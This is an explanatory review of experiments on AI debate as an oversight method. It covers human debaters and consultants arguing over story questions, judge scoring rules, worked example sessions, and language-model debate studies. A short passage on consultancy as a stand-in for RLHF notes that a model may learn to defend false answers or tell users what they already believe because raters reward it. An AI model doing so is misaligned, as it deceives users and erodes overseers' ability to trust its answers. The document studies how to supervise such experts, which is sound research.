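| | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
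| First scheme, after rebuttals | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Stricter scheme, before rebuttals | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Stricter scheme, after rebuttals | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

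Under the first scheme, the arguments lowered judges' accuracy by about two points, and the rebuttals recovered none of that loss. Under the stricter scheme, correct answers rose by 4.1 points after the rebuttals, but they also rose by 3.4 points among judgements made without any arguments. A second look at the story, or at more snippets, probably accounts for nearly all of the improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later reported a similar result for debates between language models, where judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

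Parrish and colleagues tested the results with an analysis of variance, which checks whether the averages of different conditions differ more than variation among judges would explain. The three factors were whether judges saw arguments, whether they were making their first or second judgement, and which bonus scheme applied. With abstentions excluded, none of these had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination. When the researchers used the full seven-point scale, only the bonus scheme had a significant effect, F(1, 12) = 13.2, p < 0.01.

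The 12 in that formula implies that the test compared 13 judges, fewer than the 16 selected. With so few judges, the test could easily miss a real difference of two or three points in either direction. The October study is therefore weaker evidence than the April study that arguments make no difference. It is still good evidence against a large benefit, because judges with arguments gave slightly fewer correct answers than judges without them in all four comparisons.

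Under the first scheme, judges with arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges without them. Under the stricter scheme, they were slightly less likely to be confidently wrong. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake and have no effect when mistakes are heavily penalized. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the effect of the arguments did not differ significantly between the two schemes.

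One result in the table hints that arguments helped. When the bonuses became stricter, judges without arguments gave 11.5 points fewer correct answers and 3.4 points fewer wrong ones, losing more than three correct answers for every mistake avoided. Judges with arguments gave 12.2 points fewer correct answers and 7.1 points fewer wrong ones, losing fewer than two for every mistake avoided. Reading both sides may have helped them notice which questions they did not understand. But the stricter scheme came later, when the judges had more practice, and judges with arguments had more mistakes to remove.

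Neither group did well by Bowman's standard of graceful failure, because judges facing a misleading argument did not reliably end up undecided. Even with bonuses that rewarded doubt, more than 13% of all judgements were wrong, as were about one in six of the answers that judges committed to.

### Were the arguments any good?

A null result could mean that the writing was poor. To check, the researchers picked four passages at random, and two team members rated every argument and rebuttal for those passages from 1 to 10. The rating measured how close the writer came to the best argument the passage allowed, so a writer defending a hopeless answer could still score well. First-round arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The two raters typically differed by less than two points.

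They also checked whether the rebuttals addressed the opposing arguments. Because the bonus depended only on the judge's choice, a writer could have ignored the opposing argument and just improved the first argument for their own side. They found that 90% of the rebuttals for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut.

So the writers mostly did what the researchers asked, and the researchers thought the quality respectable. But the raters belonged to the team running the study, and a rating of 7 means that they could often think of something better. The Si Pond arguments, which come from the same set, show how much a missing line can matter. The audit makes it unlikely that the writers' incompetence explains the null result, but it doesn't establish that the judges saw the best possible case for each side.

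Parrish and colleagues also read the arguments closely and found two kinds of question. In some, one answer was plainly true and the other plainly false. Honest writers pointed to the relevant facts, while dishonest writers, who took lines out of context or lied, were at a strong disadvantage. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and on these the two sides were more evenly matched. Several raters thought these questions were debatable, with one answer merely better or more complete than the other. The researchers suspect that such questions make multiple-choice reading comprehension especially difficult for debate. Barnes had come to much the same view from a separate experiment.

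### How much the authors concluded

Parrish and colleagues wrote that the set-up in their April study had little or no effect on accuracy, but that this was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They released the arguments for others to use. Bowman called the result only "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice, and said it should not change anyone's mind unless they cared about this exact, constrained version.

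The October paper goes further, concluding in its abstract that debate is not a helpful format for answering reading comprehension questions. Its final paragraph adds that debate may harm accuracy when judges have no strong reason to abstain. Parrish and colleagues leave open that it could help on other tasks, such as highly technical ones. Their claim about reading comprehension is broader than the experiment behind it. The judges read a fixed set of texts with the story open beside them and could not ask either side anything. The exchange ended after one rebuttal, so a debater whose rebuttal misquoted the story, as in the alien-ship example, never had to defend the misquotation.

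Bowman gave a more careful summary in October. The team was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", nor in settings where time and discussion were so limited. Bowman said they would now search more widely for other settings and quickly drop unpromising ones.

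## Live debate with a questioning judge: the rules of the 2023 experiment

In the autumn of 2022, Bowman's group began piloting a different kind of debate on questions about stories from the same dataset. The judge could no longer open the story, but could question both debaters and decide when to end the debate.

The rules match an agenda that Bowman and Tamera Lanham of Anthropic drafted, which Ansh Radhakrishnan quotes in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). In the 2018 example about counting primes, the debate narrows to a single claim, but Bowman and Lanham wanted an ordinary conversation that the judge would assess as a whole. Debaters would learn what convinced the judge, and the judge would learn which habits led to accurate verdicts. A debate could end undecided if neither side made a complete case. Bowman and Lanham accepted that some questions would take enormous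 resources to settle this way and others might become impossible to settle.

### One session, turn by turn

The judge first reads the question and its two answers, enters a credence for each answer, and adds any initial thoughts. Two debaters, randomly assigned to the answers, can see the story. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's.

From then on, the judge, Debater A and Debater B take turns in that order. On each turn, the judge enters new credences, which the debaters can see, and writes to one or both of them. The judge might ask a question, ask for proof of a point, or describe the plot as they understand it for the debaters to correct. The judge then either accepts a penalty to continue for another round or stops, in which case their current credences become the verdict. Afterwards, the platform reveals the answer marked correct, and everyone fills in a form about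 how the debate went.

A debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, or about 125 words, and up to 250 of those characters can be quotes from the story. The two debaters can therefore show the judge at most 500 characters of the story per round, or 1.8% of an average story.

Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so a judge who saw when each speech arrived could have guessed who was lying. Michael and colleagues prevented this by holding back each speech until both debaters had finished. They also kept participants from seeing one another's names until everyone had filled in the form.

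### What a certified quote guarantees

The platform highlights certified quotes in yellow to show the judge that they match the story word for word. It also lists them in a side panel in the order they appear in the story, so the judge can work out what happened first. Debaters can type other lines from the story as ordinary text, but the judge can't verify that those lines are accurate.

A debater can still cut a certified quote short. One published debate is about *Jupiter's Joke*, a story in which a man named Casey Ritter visits scorpion-like creatures on Jupiter. To argue that their queen disliked humans, the dishonest debater quoted her saying "An earthman?" The honest debater then quoted the line with its next words, "Like Pard Hoskins?", and argued that she was angry only because she linked Ritter with Hoskins. The correction used up some of the honest debater's 250 characters.

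### Scoring the judge

At the end of a debate, the judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the credence the judge finally gives the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. The best possible score is 0, and a judge who stays at 50% and stops at the start scores log₂(0.5) = −1. The table shows some other scores before the charge for extra rounds.

| Credence in the favoured answer | Score if it is right | Score if it is wrong |
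|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| 75% | −0.42 | −2.00 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |

Raising the credence in an answer from 90% to 99% adds only 0.14 to a judge's score if that answer is right and subtracts 3.32 if it is wrong. A judge who put 100% on the wrong answer would score minus infinity. The judge's screen showed, for each answer, the score the current credences would give if that answer were correct.

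This is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their highest expected score only when they report the probabilities they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Simpler rules often lack this property. If the score were just the credence in the correct answer, a judge who is 70% sure of answer A would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%, so the judge would do better to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic rule, the same judge can expect −0.88 from reporting 70%, −1.10 from 90% and −2.00 from 99%.

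The proof is short. Let q be the judge's real belief in answer A, and p the credence they report. Their expected score is

q log₂(p) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p) − 0.05t.

The last term is the same whatever p is, so it cannot affect what the judge should report. Subtracting this expected score from the one for an honest report (p = q) gives the advantage of honesty:

D = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

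This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and it is never negative. To see why, use the fact that ln(x) ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Then

−D ln(2) = q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (p − q) + (q − p) = 0.

So D is at least zero, and it equals zero only when p = q. Any report other than the judge's real belief lowers their expected score.

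The forecasting site Metaculus also uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The proof assumes that people want the highest average score, which the researchers asked participants to aim for. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, which affected only their place on a leaderboard. A judge who cared mainly about finishing first might have had a reason to gamble, although the penalty for confident mistakes makes that risky over many debates.

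The scoring rule also differs slightly from what Bowman wanted. In the talk about the NYU work, Bowman said that a judge might think one debater had done much better and still stay at 50–50, because that debater had not made a complete case. But under the rule, a judge who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct loses points on average by entering 50%. The rule lets judges express doubt with only a small penalty, but it does not reward them for demanding proof before they lean either way.

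### When another round is worth its price

Judges lost points for extra rounds because a long enough debate would have revealed the whole story. A judge who started at 50% could gain at most 1 point by becoming certain, and the penalty for 20 extra rounds would cancel that gain. By then, the debaters could have quoted less than two-fifths of an average story.

Michael and colleagues chose the penalty of 0.05 per round by considering a judge who is 90% confident. If that confidence is accurate, the judge's expected score is 0.9 log₂(0.9) + 0.1 log₂(0.1) = −0.469. At 92% it is −0.402, a gain of 0.067, so a round that raises the judge's confidence by two points is worth the penalty. At 91% it is −0.436, and the gain of 0.033 is less than the penalty. The researchers hoped this would keep judges going until they were very confident or quite sure that more rounds would not help.

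The same change in the middle of the scale, from 50% to 60%, raises the judge's expected score by only 0.03. A judge who starts undecided has to reach about 63% to make up for the penalty for a single round.

This calculation treats the rise in confidence as certain. But a judge who knew that the next round would take them to 92% should already be at 92%. Another round is worth having because it might show that the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge at 90% thinks there is an eight-in-nine chance that the next round will take them to 95%, and a one-in-nine chance that it will leave them at 50%. Their expected confidence is still 90%, yet their expected score rises from −0.469 to −0.366, a gain of about twice the penalty for a round. A judge who feels fairly sure therefore has good reason to let the other side reply. Judges in the experiment still often stopped too early, and the researchers suggest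 that this was because another round took time and effort, which they had not accounted for.

### Scoring the debaters

Each debater scored log₂ of the judge's final credence in their answer, regardless of the debate's length. If longer debates had lowered debaters' scores, a debater who expected to lose could have scored higher by arguing worse and losing sooner. Separate leaderboards ranked people as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters.

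A debater always gained by raising the judge's credence in their answer, but gained more per percentage point when that credence was low. Moving a judge from 1% to 10% was worth 3.3 points, while moving one from 50% to 99% was worth just under 1. Dishonest debaters therefore had more to gain from creating some doubt when they were losing badly than from winning an even debate decisively.

These incentives did not always make debaters try hard. The 2022 writers had earned a cash bonus for each judge they persuaded, whereas Bowman describes the rewards in 2023 as "cookies and praise". In one debate, picked at random for the appendix, the dishonest debater spent a turn asking for the judge's vote because it would make the debater happy. The judge put 99% on the other answer. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters may have given up too easily, which would make debate look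 better than it is.

### What the pilots changed

The researchers first tested the rules on themselves to compare set-ups and choose the limits, then recruited members of NYU's debate team for full trials. They found that debaters often left space unused when allowed longer speeches, and that shorter speeches made it hard to build a coherent argument.

The most important pilot finding was that debates had problems when the judge only read. In some early trials run this way, the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. They could not tell whether they had answered a point to the judge's satisfaction, and opponents could bait them into arguing it repeatedly. Judges were sometimes confused about something basic that neither debater thought to explain. The debates also often ended too soon because honest debaters overestimated how convincing their case was. Michael and colleagues compare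 this to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. A quote may seem decisive to someone who has read the story, while someone who has not cannot see why it matters.

Letting the judge speak addresses all of these problems. The debaters learn from the judge's questions and credences what still needs explaining, and the judge decides when to end the debate.

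The pilots also led the researchers to have both debaters open simultaneously and speak in turn after that. A debater who opened alone could decide how the judge first saw the question, and a dishonest debater who spoke second could build a story around the honest one's argument. Simultaneous openings prevent both. The later speeches were sequential so that each debater answered the last point and the judge could follow the debate.

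### Why judges did not have to punish every lie

Under the 2018 proposal, judges were to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. The NYU team dropped this rule and asked judges only for the probability that each answer was the one the question writer had marked as correct. If lies are easier to expose than truths when both sides play perfectly, a perfect debater never lies, so the old rule would not hurt honest debaters. But human debaters make mistakes, and judges cannot always tell a lie from a misreading. The researchers also wanted to see which norms would form on their own.

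A norm against lying formed anyway, as judges usually turned strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie. This norm could also punish honest mistakes, as it did in the debate over *Jupiter's Joke*. The honest debater said that some stolen emeralds were already on Jupiter, and the dishonest one quoted a line placing them on Mars. The honest debater admitted reading too quickly and explained why the mistake did not affect the answer. The judge called it the second "flat-out lie" from that side, said it was enough to settle the vote, and put 90% on the wrong answer. The old rule would have required the same verdict. Michael and colleagues expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. This is reasonable, since stronger debaters should make fewer innocent mistakes.

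### The participants and the cost

Nineteen people took part, all NYU employees at the time. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. In a 2024 talk, Michael said the researchers had hired half of the debate team. Six participants belonged to the research team, and three of these had also debated competitively for at least a year. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. Bowman said law students would have suited the work just as well, but debaters were easier to hire and were excited about it.

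All six researchers who took part co-wrote the paper, and they judged as well as debated. When they judged, they did not know which answer was correct, but they knew what the experiment was meant to test.

The sessions ran from February to August 2023. Participants could log in at any time to read or take a turn, and the researchers also asked everyone to work during certain hours each week so that replies came quickly. Usually two or three people read a given story and debated questions about it while the others judged. Nobody judged more than one question per story, because the first debate would have revealed some of the plot.

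Once everyone had finished with a story, the group could discuss it. In regular feedback sessions, they went over debates that had gone wrong and discussed how debaters and judges could improve. Judges also learned the right answer after every debate. The researchers hoped this feedback would bring debaters and judges as close as possible to an equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy. They note that judges may not get such feedback once a system is in use, because nobody may know the right answer.

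Each debate probably took about two hours of people's combined time. Bowman recalled students coming in for several hours a week over several months. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

### A debate about *The Cool War*

The most detailed example in the paper is the debate about why Pashkov, the Soviet agent in Fetler's *The Cool War* (1963), sells arms to two Cubans. The answer marked correct is that he wanted a scapegoat, and the distractor is that he wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues picked this debate because its judge reached the correct answer, while a judge who questioned a single adviser about the same question did not, so it shows how the rules can work but not how often they do.

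The judge began at 50% for each answer. The honest debater first admitted that the story was confusing, then explained that Pashkov is on a mission to kidnap an American colonel who has had surgery to look like him. The debater quoted one passage about the police arresting two Cuban agents and finding a cache of small arms, and another in which the Cubans claimed that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The dishonest debater described the same mission and quoted Pashkov's remark about disturbances close to the United States.

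The judge wrongly complained that the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms, and partly because of this mistake, their credence in the marked answer fell to 30%. They asked the honest debater what an ambulance had to do with the plot and whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and asked the dishonest debater to quote the whole conversation about the sale.

The honest debater pointed out the mistake, quoted Pashkov giving his hospital gown size as "Short and fat", and explained that he needed the ambulance to switch places with the colonel. The dishonest debater called the ambulance irrelevant and quoted more friendly talk between Pashkov and the Cubans. The judge apologised for missing the arms, blaming their state of mind the week before, and went up to 60%. They now wanted to know how the Cubans had been framed, and asked again for the full conversation.

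The honest debater replied by quoting a line in which Pashkov drops an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. In another quoted line, an official finds the car with an invoice for six cases of ammunition inside. The dishonest debater explained that the full conversation was too long for the quote limit and quoted as much as would fit. The excerpt included Pashkov slipping an invoice into his pocket during the sale, which supported the honest debater's account.

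The judge put 99% on the marked answer. They noted that all of the honest debater's evidence came later in the story than the dishonest debater's, and that the dishonest debater had not disputed any of that evidence. Both debaters had quoted accurately, and the order of the quotes helped the judge see how the plot fitted together. The judge's repeated request had also led the dishonest debater to give a line that damaged their own case.

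The judge chose to continue twice, so their score was log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or about −0.11. If they had stopped after the opening statements, they would have scored log₂(0.3) ≈ −1.74, worse than the −1 for 50% confidence in each answer. The honest debater scored −0.01 and the dishonest one −6.64.

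## Consultancy: the judge questions one adviser who may be wrong

To measure what the second debater adds, Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with a single expert, which they call consultancy. The judge sees the question and both answers but talks to only one person, the consultant, who has read the story and defends one of the answers. The researchers assigned the consultant the correct answer to defend half of the time. The judge knows these odds and which answer the consultant is defending, but not whether it is correct.

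The other rules are nearly the same as in a debate, but the consultant can write up to 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 characters of certified quotes. Both limits are twice a debater's, so the judge can receive as much text and evidence per round as from two debaters.

### A stand-in for RLHF

In the 2024 talk, Michael called consultancy "the stand in for RLHF". In both, a person who lacks the relevant knowledge has to evaluate the claims of one expert who may be unreliable. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent the worst case, in which the researchers require the expert to deceive the judge. Nobody instructs a model in RLHF to defend a false answer, but it may learn to do so if raters reward it, for example when it tells users what they already believe.

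A model trained with RLHF may also be right much more than half of the time. Michael explained the 50% rule in a reply to *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post by Fabien Roger that criticises this baseline. If people know that a model is right 90% of the time, they can match that accuracy without supervising it, by accepting everything it tells them. Their accuracy would then not measure how well the supervision method works. Under the 50% rule, always believing the consultant gives 50% accuracy, and so does flipping a coin. Any accuracy above 50% must come from what the judge learned in the session. Michael added that nobody should use consultancy in this form to answer real questions.

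Consultancy gives the supervisor one advantage over RLHF. Raters in RLHF usually score or rank finished answers, while a judge in consultancy can question the consultant for as many rounds as they think worthwhile.

### How often dishonest consultants won

Judges were right in 74% of the 96 human consultancies, compared with 84% of human debates. Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in the other 60% of those cases. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, because the average of 88% and 60% is 74%.

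The two rates at which judges believed consultants determine the accuracy. Let *h* be the share of honest consultants whom judges believe and *d* the share of dishonest ones. Judges are right when they believe an honest consultant or reject a dishonest one, so their accuracy is

½*h* + ½(1 − *d*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *d*).

Judges believed honest consultants 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time, for an average accuracy of 74% across the two cases. If judges became more trusting in general, both rates would rise and accuracy might not change. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the consultants lied unless it is compared with the rate for honest ones. About 48 sessions had a dishonest consultant, so the 95% margin of error on the 40% figure is roughly plus or minus 14 points.

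The judges agreed that consultancies felt much harder to judge than debates. They could not tell whether a consultant was lying outright or hiding relevant parts of the story.

### What each side learned

Participants already had plenty of experience with debates when the researchers began regular feedback sessions, so much of the discussion was about consultancy. Judges learned to demand a lot of evidence, since there was no opposing debater to supply it. The platform numbers quotes by their position in the story, so a judge can ask for the lines before or after a quote, or for a passage the consultant hasn't mentioned. Asking the consultant to explain those lines might force them to contradict themselves.

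Another tactic was for the judge to make up a story in which the other answer was correct and ask the consultant to disprove it. This makes both honest and dishonest consultants search harder for evidence, and gives the dishonest ones more chances to slip up. Asking for evidence against the other answer was more reliable than asking for evidence in its favour, because a dishonest consultant could more easily claim that there was no evidence in its favour.

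Dishonest consultants learned that they could succeed by denying that contrary evidence existed, but that it was sometimes better to appear to cooperate, especially with a suspicious judge. If a consultant claimed the other answer had no support, the judge might wonder why the question writer had included it. Judges learned not to trust consultants just because they were responsive.

A consultancy about *Muck Man* shows how well the questioning can work. The consultant was arguing for the wrong answer, that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling" (a person whose body is altered to live on another planet) was superhuman powers. The correct answer was efficient labour and a shorter prison sentence. Early on, the consultant quoted a fragment about the "advantages of changeling bodies". The judge kept asking for the surrounding text and eventually listed the exact gaps to fill. The consultant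 filled one of them but left out seven words in the middle. The judge noticed and insisted on seeing the missing words, which said that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge's credence in the correct answer rose from 60% to 90% and stayed there.

This took eight extra rounds, which left the judge with a score of about −0.55. The consultant had also made a mistake in the opening speech, which mentioned the shorter prison sentence because "debater B" would surely bring it up, although there was no debater B. Michael and colleagues describe the judge's success as atypical for consultancies.

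### The same question without an opponent

Another consultancy used the same question as the debate described earlier, why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans in *The Cool War*. The consultant defended the wrong answer, that Pashkov wanted trouble for the Americans. The consultant's opening speech repeats much of the dishonest debater's almost word for word, so the same person probably played both parts, though for different judges.

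The judge stayed at 50% for four rounds, complained about a lack of evidence, and then asked what a dishonest debater would quote in support of the other answer. The consultant seemed to comply, saying that near the end of the story the police arrest two Cuban agents and find a cache of arms, but that it would be hard to make a case out of that. The consultant's quote stopped just before the Cubans say that "a fat little Russian" has framed them, a line the honest debater had quoted in the opening speech of the debate. After the consultant's reply, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer.

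The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, a tactic from the feedback sessions, but neither passage was about the arms sale. When the judge asked for proof of Pashkov's intentions, the consultant repeated the line about favouring disturbances close to the United States and claimed it could hardly be more explicit. The judge conceded the point and finally assigned 60% probability to the wrong answer, noting that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

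After ten extra rounds, the judge's score was log₂(0.4) − 0.5, or about −1.82. They would have scored −1 by stopping at the start, and the judge in the debate scored −0.11.

This judge did see one important clue. In the third speech, the consultant typed out part of the arms sale scene, including the moment when an invoice ends up in Pashkov's pocket. In the debate, the honest debater explained that Pashkov later plants this invoice in a stolen car to incriminate the Cubans. The consultant had no reason to explain this, so the judge couldn't know that the invoice mattered.

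### Why silence does not win half the time

The 40% figure puzzled habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, a post that shared the study on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A dishonest consultant could apparently win half of the time by refusing to answer any questions, because the judge would know nothing about the story and have to guess. The puzzle was why consultants who had read the story, and could say anything they liked about it, did worse than that.

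Michael replied on Twitter that the judge can see which answer the consultant is defending, so a consultant who refused to talk would immediately reveal that the answer was wrong. This resolved the puzzle for habryka, though habryka was still surprised that the figure was so low.

The reply depends on honest consultants wanting to talk. Suppose that honest consultants refuse to answer questions in a share *a* of sessions and dishonest ones in a share *b*. Since each kind is equally common, a judge who meets a silent consultant should believe that the consultant is dishonest with probability

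*b* / (*a* + *b*).

If 2% of honest consultants and 20% of dishonest ones stay silent, a silent consultant has a 0.20/0.22, or 91%, chance of being dishonest. Since there are only two possible answers, the judge should put 91% on the one the consultant is not defending. Silence would win half of the time only if honest consultants were silent just as often, but honest consultants win about 88% of the time by talking, so they have little reason to stay silent. If dishonest consultants were always silent and honest ones never were, judges would never be wrong.

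A dishonest consultant therefore has to behave like an honest one. If the imitation were perfect, judges would believe both kinds equally often (*h* = *d*), and accuracy would be 50%. The 48-point gap between 88% and 40% shows how far the human consultants were from perfect imitation.

Judges have a harder time with a consultant who talks a great deal and leaves out one thing. The *Cool War* consultant gave eleven speeches without quoting the line about the Russian. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later used a language model as the judge, and its instructions for consultancy included "you must be able to reason from absence". If an honest consultant would have had a stronger case, the judge should reject this one. But a judge who has not read the story has to guess how strong an honest case would be. The *Cool War* judge sensed that something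 was missing, and the consultant blamed the story for being confusing and vague. The excuse was believable because the honest debater had also called the story confusing.

Honest consultants can also have little evidence to quote. In one randomly chosen session, the question was what the highest authority is that any woman holds on the planet in *The Desert and the Stars*. The consultant correctly argued for "servant" over "farmer", and so had to show that the story contains no women farmers. They offered to paste in the whole story, found that it was too long, and instead quoted the places where it mentions farming. The judge put 98% on the correct answer but remarked that "for all i know key ev could have been left out".

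### Is one adviser too weak a comparison?

A debate judge hears a case for each answer and each side's replies to the other, while a consultancy judge hears one adviser argue for one answer. If judges do better with debate, the reason could be that opponents expose each other's mistakes, as the theory behind debate predicts, or that hearing two one-sided cases is more useful than hearing one. Comparing debate with consultancy cannot separate these explanations.

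Roger makes a related complaint in *Open consultancy*, describing ordinary consultancy as roughly a one-round debate with one side removed at random. Roger instead proposes training the expert to be as convincing as possible, letting it choose which answer to defend, and accepting the answer it chooses. If the truth is easier to argue for, even an expert that doesn't care about the truth will choose it in order to win.

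The human results offer some support for this idea. Honest consultants won about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, so a consultant who cared only about winning would usually do better with the correct answer. But these are averages, and a consultant might do better with the wrong answer on questions like the one about Pashkov, where an explicit quote supports the wrong answer and the right one depends on connecting several scenes.

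One commenter on Roger's post doubted that truth has this advantage when the judge hears only one side. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another day, a plausible argument that it is irrational. Seeing both would force them to compare the two. Michael objected that debaters could also choose their answers, as in the 2018 proposal, so the fair comparison for Roger's method is a debate with the same freedom. I see no reason to dispute either point. Given both, ordinary consultancy is still a useful test of how much a judge can learn, but a poor alternative to debate in practice.

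Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal still compare debate with consultancy in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of newer language models, and find that debate does better when the judge is capable enough.

### Two consultants who never meet

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* added two stronger baselines to identify the source of debate's advantage. The experts and the judge were language models, and the judge could not ask questions. Each expert gave two speeches about a story from the same dataset, which was hidden from the judge.

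In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the researchers average the results. This corrects for a judge who is too trusting. Suppose answer A is correct. After hearing the consultant for A, the judge puts 80% on A. After hearing the consultant for B, with no memory of the first session, the judge puts 70% on B, leaving 30% on A. Scored separately, the judge is right once and wrong once, but the average credence in A is 55%, so the combined verdict is right. The human judges of 2023 might have benefited from this, because they sided with the consultant in about 64% of sessions (the average of 88% and 40%), although the consultant was right in only half.

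In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and gives one verdict. For the judge, this differs from debate only in that neither consultant has seen the other's speeches, so they cannot reply to each other.

The table shows how often the judge was right. The researchers sorted the questions by asking a debating model which answer it would rather defend. They called a question easier if the model chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and harder otherwise.

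| Method | What the judge reads | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 73.5% | 56.7% | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, separately | 79.2% | 59.3% | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 82.2% | 62.0% | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 82.5% | 65.7% | 77% |

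Debate led single consultancy by 9 points on both the easier and the harder questions. On the easier questions, ensembling accounts for 5.7 of those points and reading the cases together for another 3.0, which leaves 0.3 for debate itself. On the harder questions, the same two steps account for 2.6 and 2.7 points, which leaves 3.7 for debate itself.

The evidence for a lead that remains only on harder questions is weak, though supporters of debate would hope for one because oversight is most needed there. The test used 433 questions, of which about 147 counted as harder, so 3.7 points amounts to five or six questions. The researchers averaged over several versions of each model, which makes the figures steadier but does not add questions.

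Debate's remaining lead over double consultancy may not come from the debaters' replies to each other. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply, as after longer ones. A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as a one-turn double consultancy, and the two differ only in how the researchers trained the models. Judges were still more accurate with debate in the later stages of training, which suggests that training against an opponent taught the models to make more useful arguments.

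Double consultancy is also a closer match than single consultancy for RLHF in which raters compare two answers. The match is inexact because two answers from the same model may make the same mistake, while the two consultants always disagree.

The 2023 experiment had no double consultancy, so nobody knows how much of the 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy came from hearing both sides. If the proportions were the same as for the language models, where double consultancy closed about 7 of the 9 points, the opponents' replies would account for about 2 points. Replies probably mattered more with people, who were much better than the models at answering each other. In the *Cool War* debate, two consultants working separately could have quoted the arms sale and the arrest. But the judge learned only from a reply that the friendly conversation came before the betrayal, and gave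 that order as a reason for the verdict.

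## What the 413 sessions showed

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, all with human judges, including the two about *The Cool War*. People played the experts in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 played them in the other 163 sessions. Judges' accuracy in the GPT-4 sessions fell between their accuracy in the human debates and their accuracy in the human consultancies.

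| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Expert text per round (limit 1,500 characters) | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| New quotes per round (limit 500 characters) | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Information gained per round | 0.09 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
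| Calibration error of final verdicts | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and flaws in the questions put the estimated ceiling at 92.5%, so the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy is larger than it sounds. Judges fell 18.5 points short of that ceiling in consultancies and 8.5 points short in debates. If these figures are right, avoidable mistakes were less than half as common in debates as in consultancies.

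### What the judge had to read

Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, based on averages of 2.7 and 4.0 rounds. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But debaters used more of their character allowance in each round, so the reduction in reading was much smaller. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters of expert text in an average debate and 4,020 in an average consultancy, a reduction of 11%.

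Debate judges had less to read mainly because the experts quoted less of the story. The same multiplication gives about 980 characters of quotation in a debate and 1,610 in a consultancy. The experts' own words came to about 2,580 characters in a debate and 2,410 in a consultancy. Debate judges were right more often despite reading much less of the story.

Michael and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes a debater's unsupported claims more believable. If a debater says something about the plot and the other side cannot refute it, the judge has some reason to accept it without a quote. A consultant has no opponent to check their claims, so they have to rely on evidence. This is plausible, but the judges' habits probably contributed too, since the feedback sessions had taught them to press consultants for as many quotes as possible.

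Judges saw little of the story under either procedure. Even in consultancies they saw less than 6% of it on average, so they cannot have reached their verdicts by piecing together the whole plot. Michael and colleagues find this promising for questions that draw on bodies of knowledge too large for any judge to read. The experiments support that hope only for questions that a few quotes can settle.

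The savings also apply only to the judge. A debate requires two people who have read the story, while a consultancy requires one. The extra expert matters little if the experts are copies of a cheap language model, but would matter a great deal if they were people.

### Better off not starting

Under the scoring rule, a judge who entered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Consultancy sessions averaged −1.24, so judges would have scored better on average by entering 50% and skipping the session. Michael and colleagues compare this to flipping a coin at the start, but the comparison holds only if the judge reports 50% instead of betting on how the coin lands.

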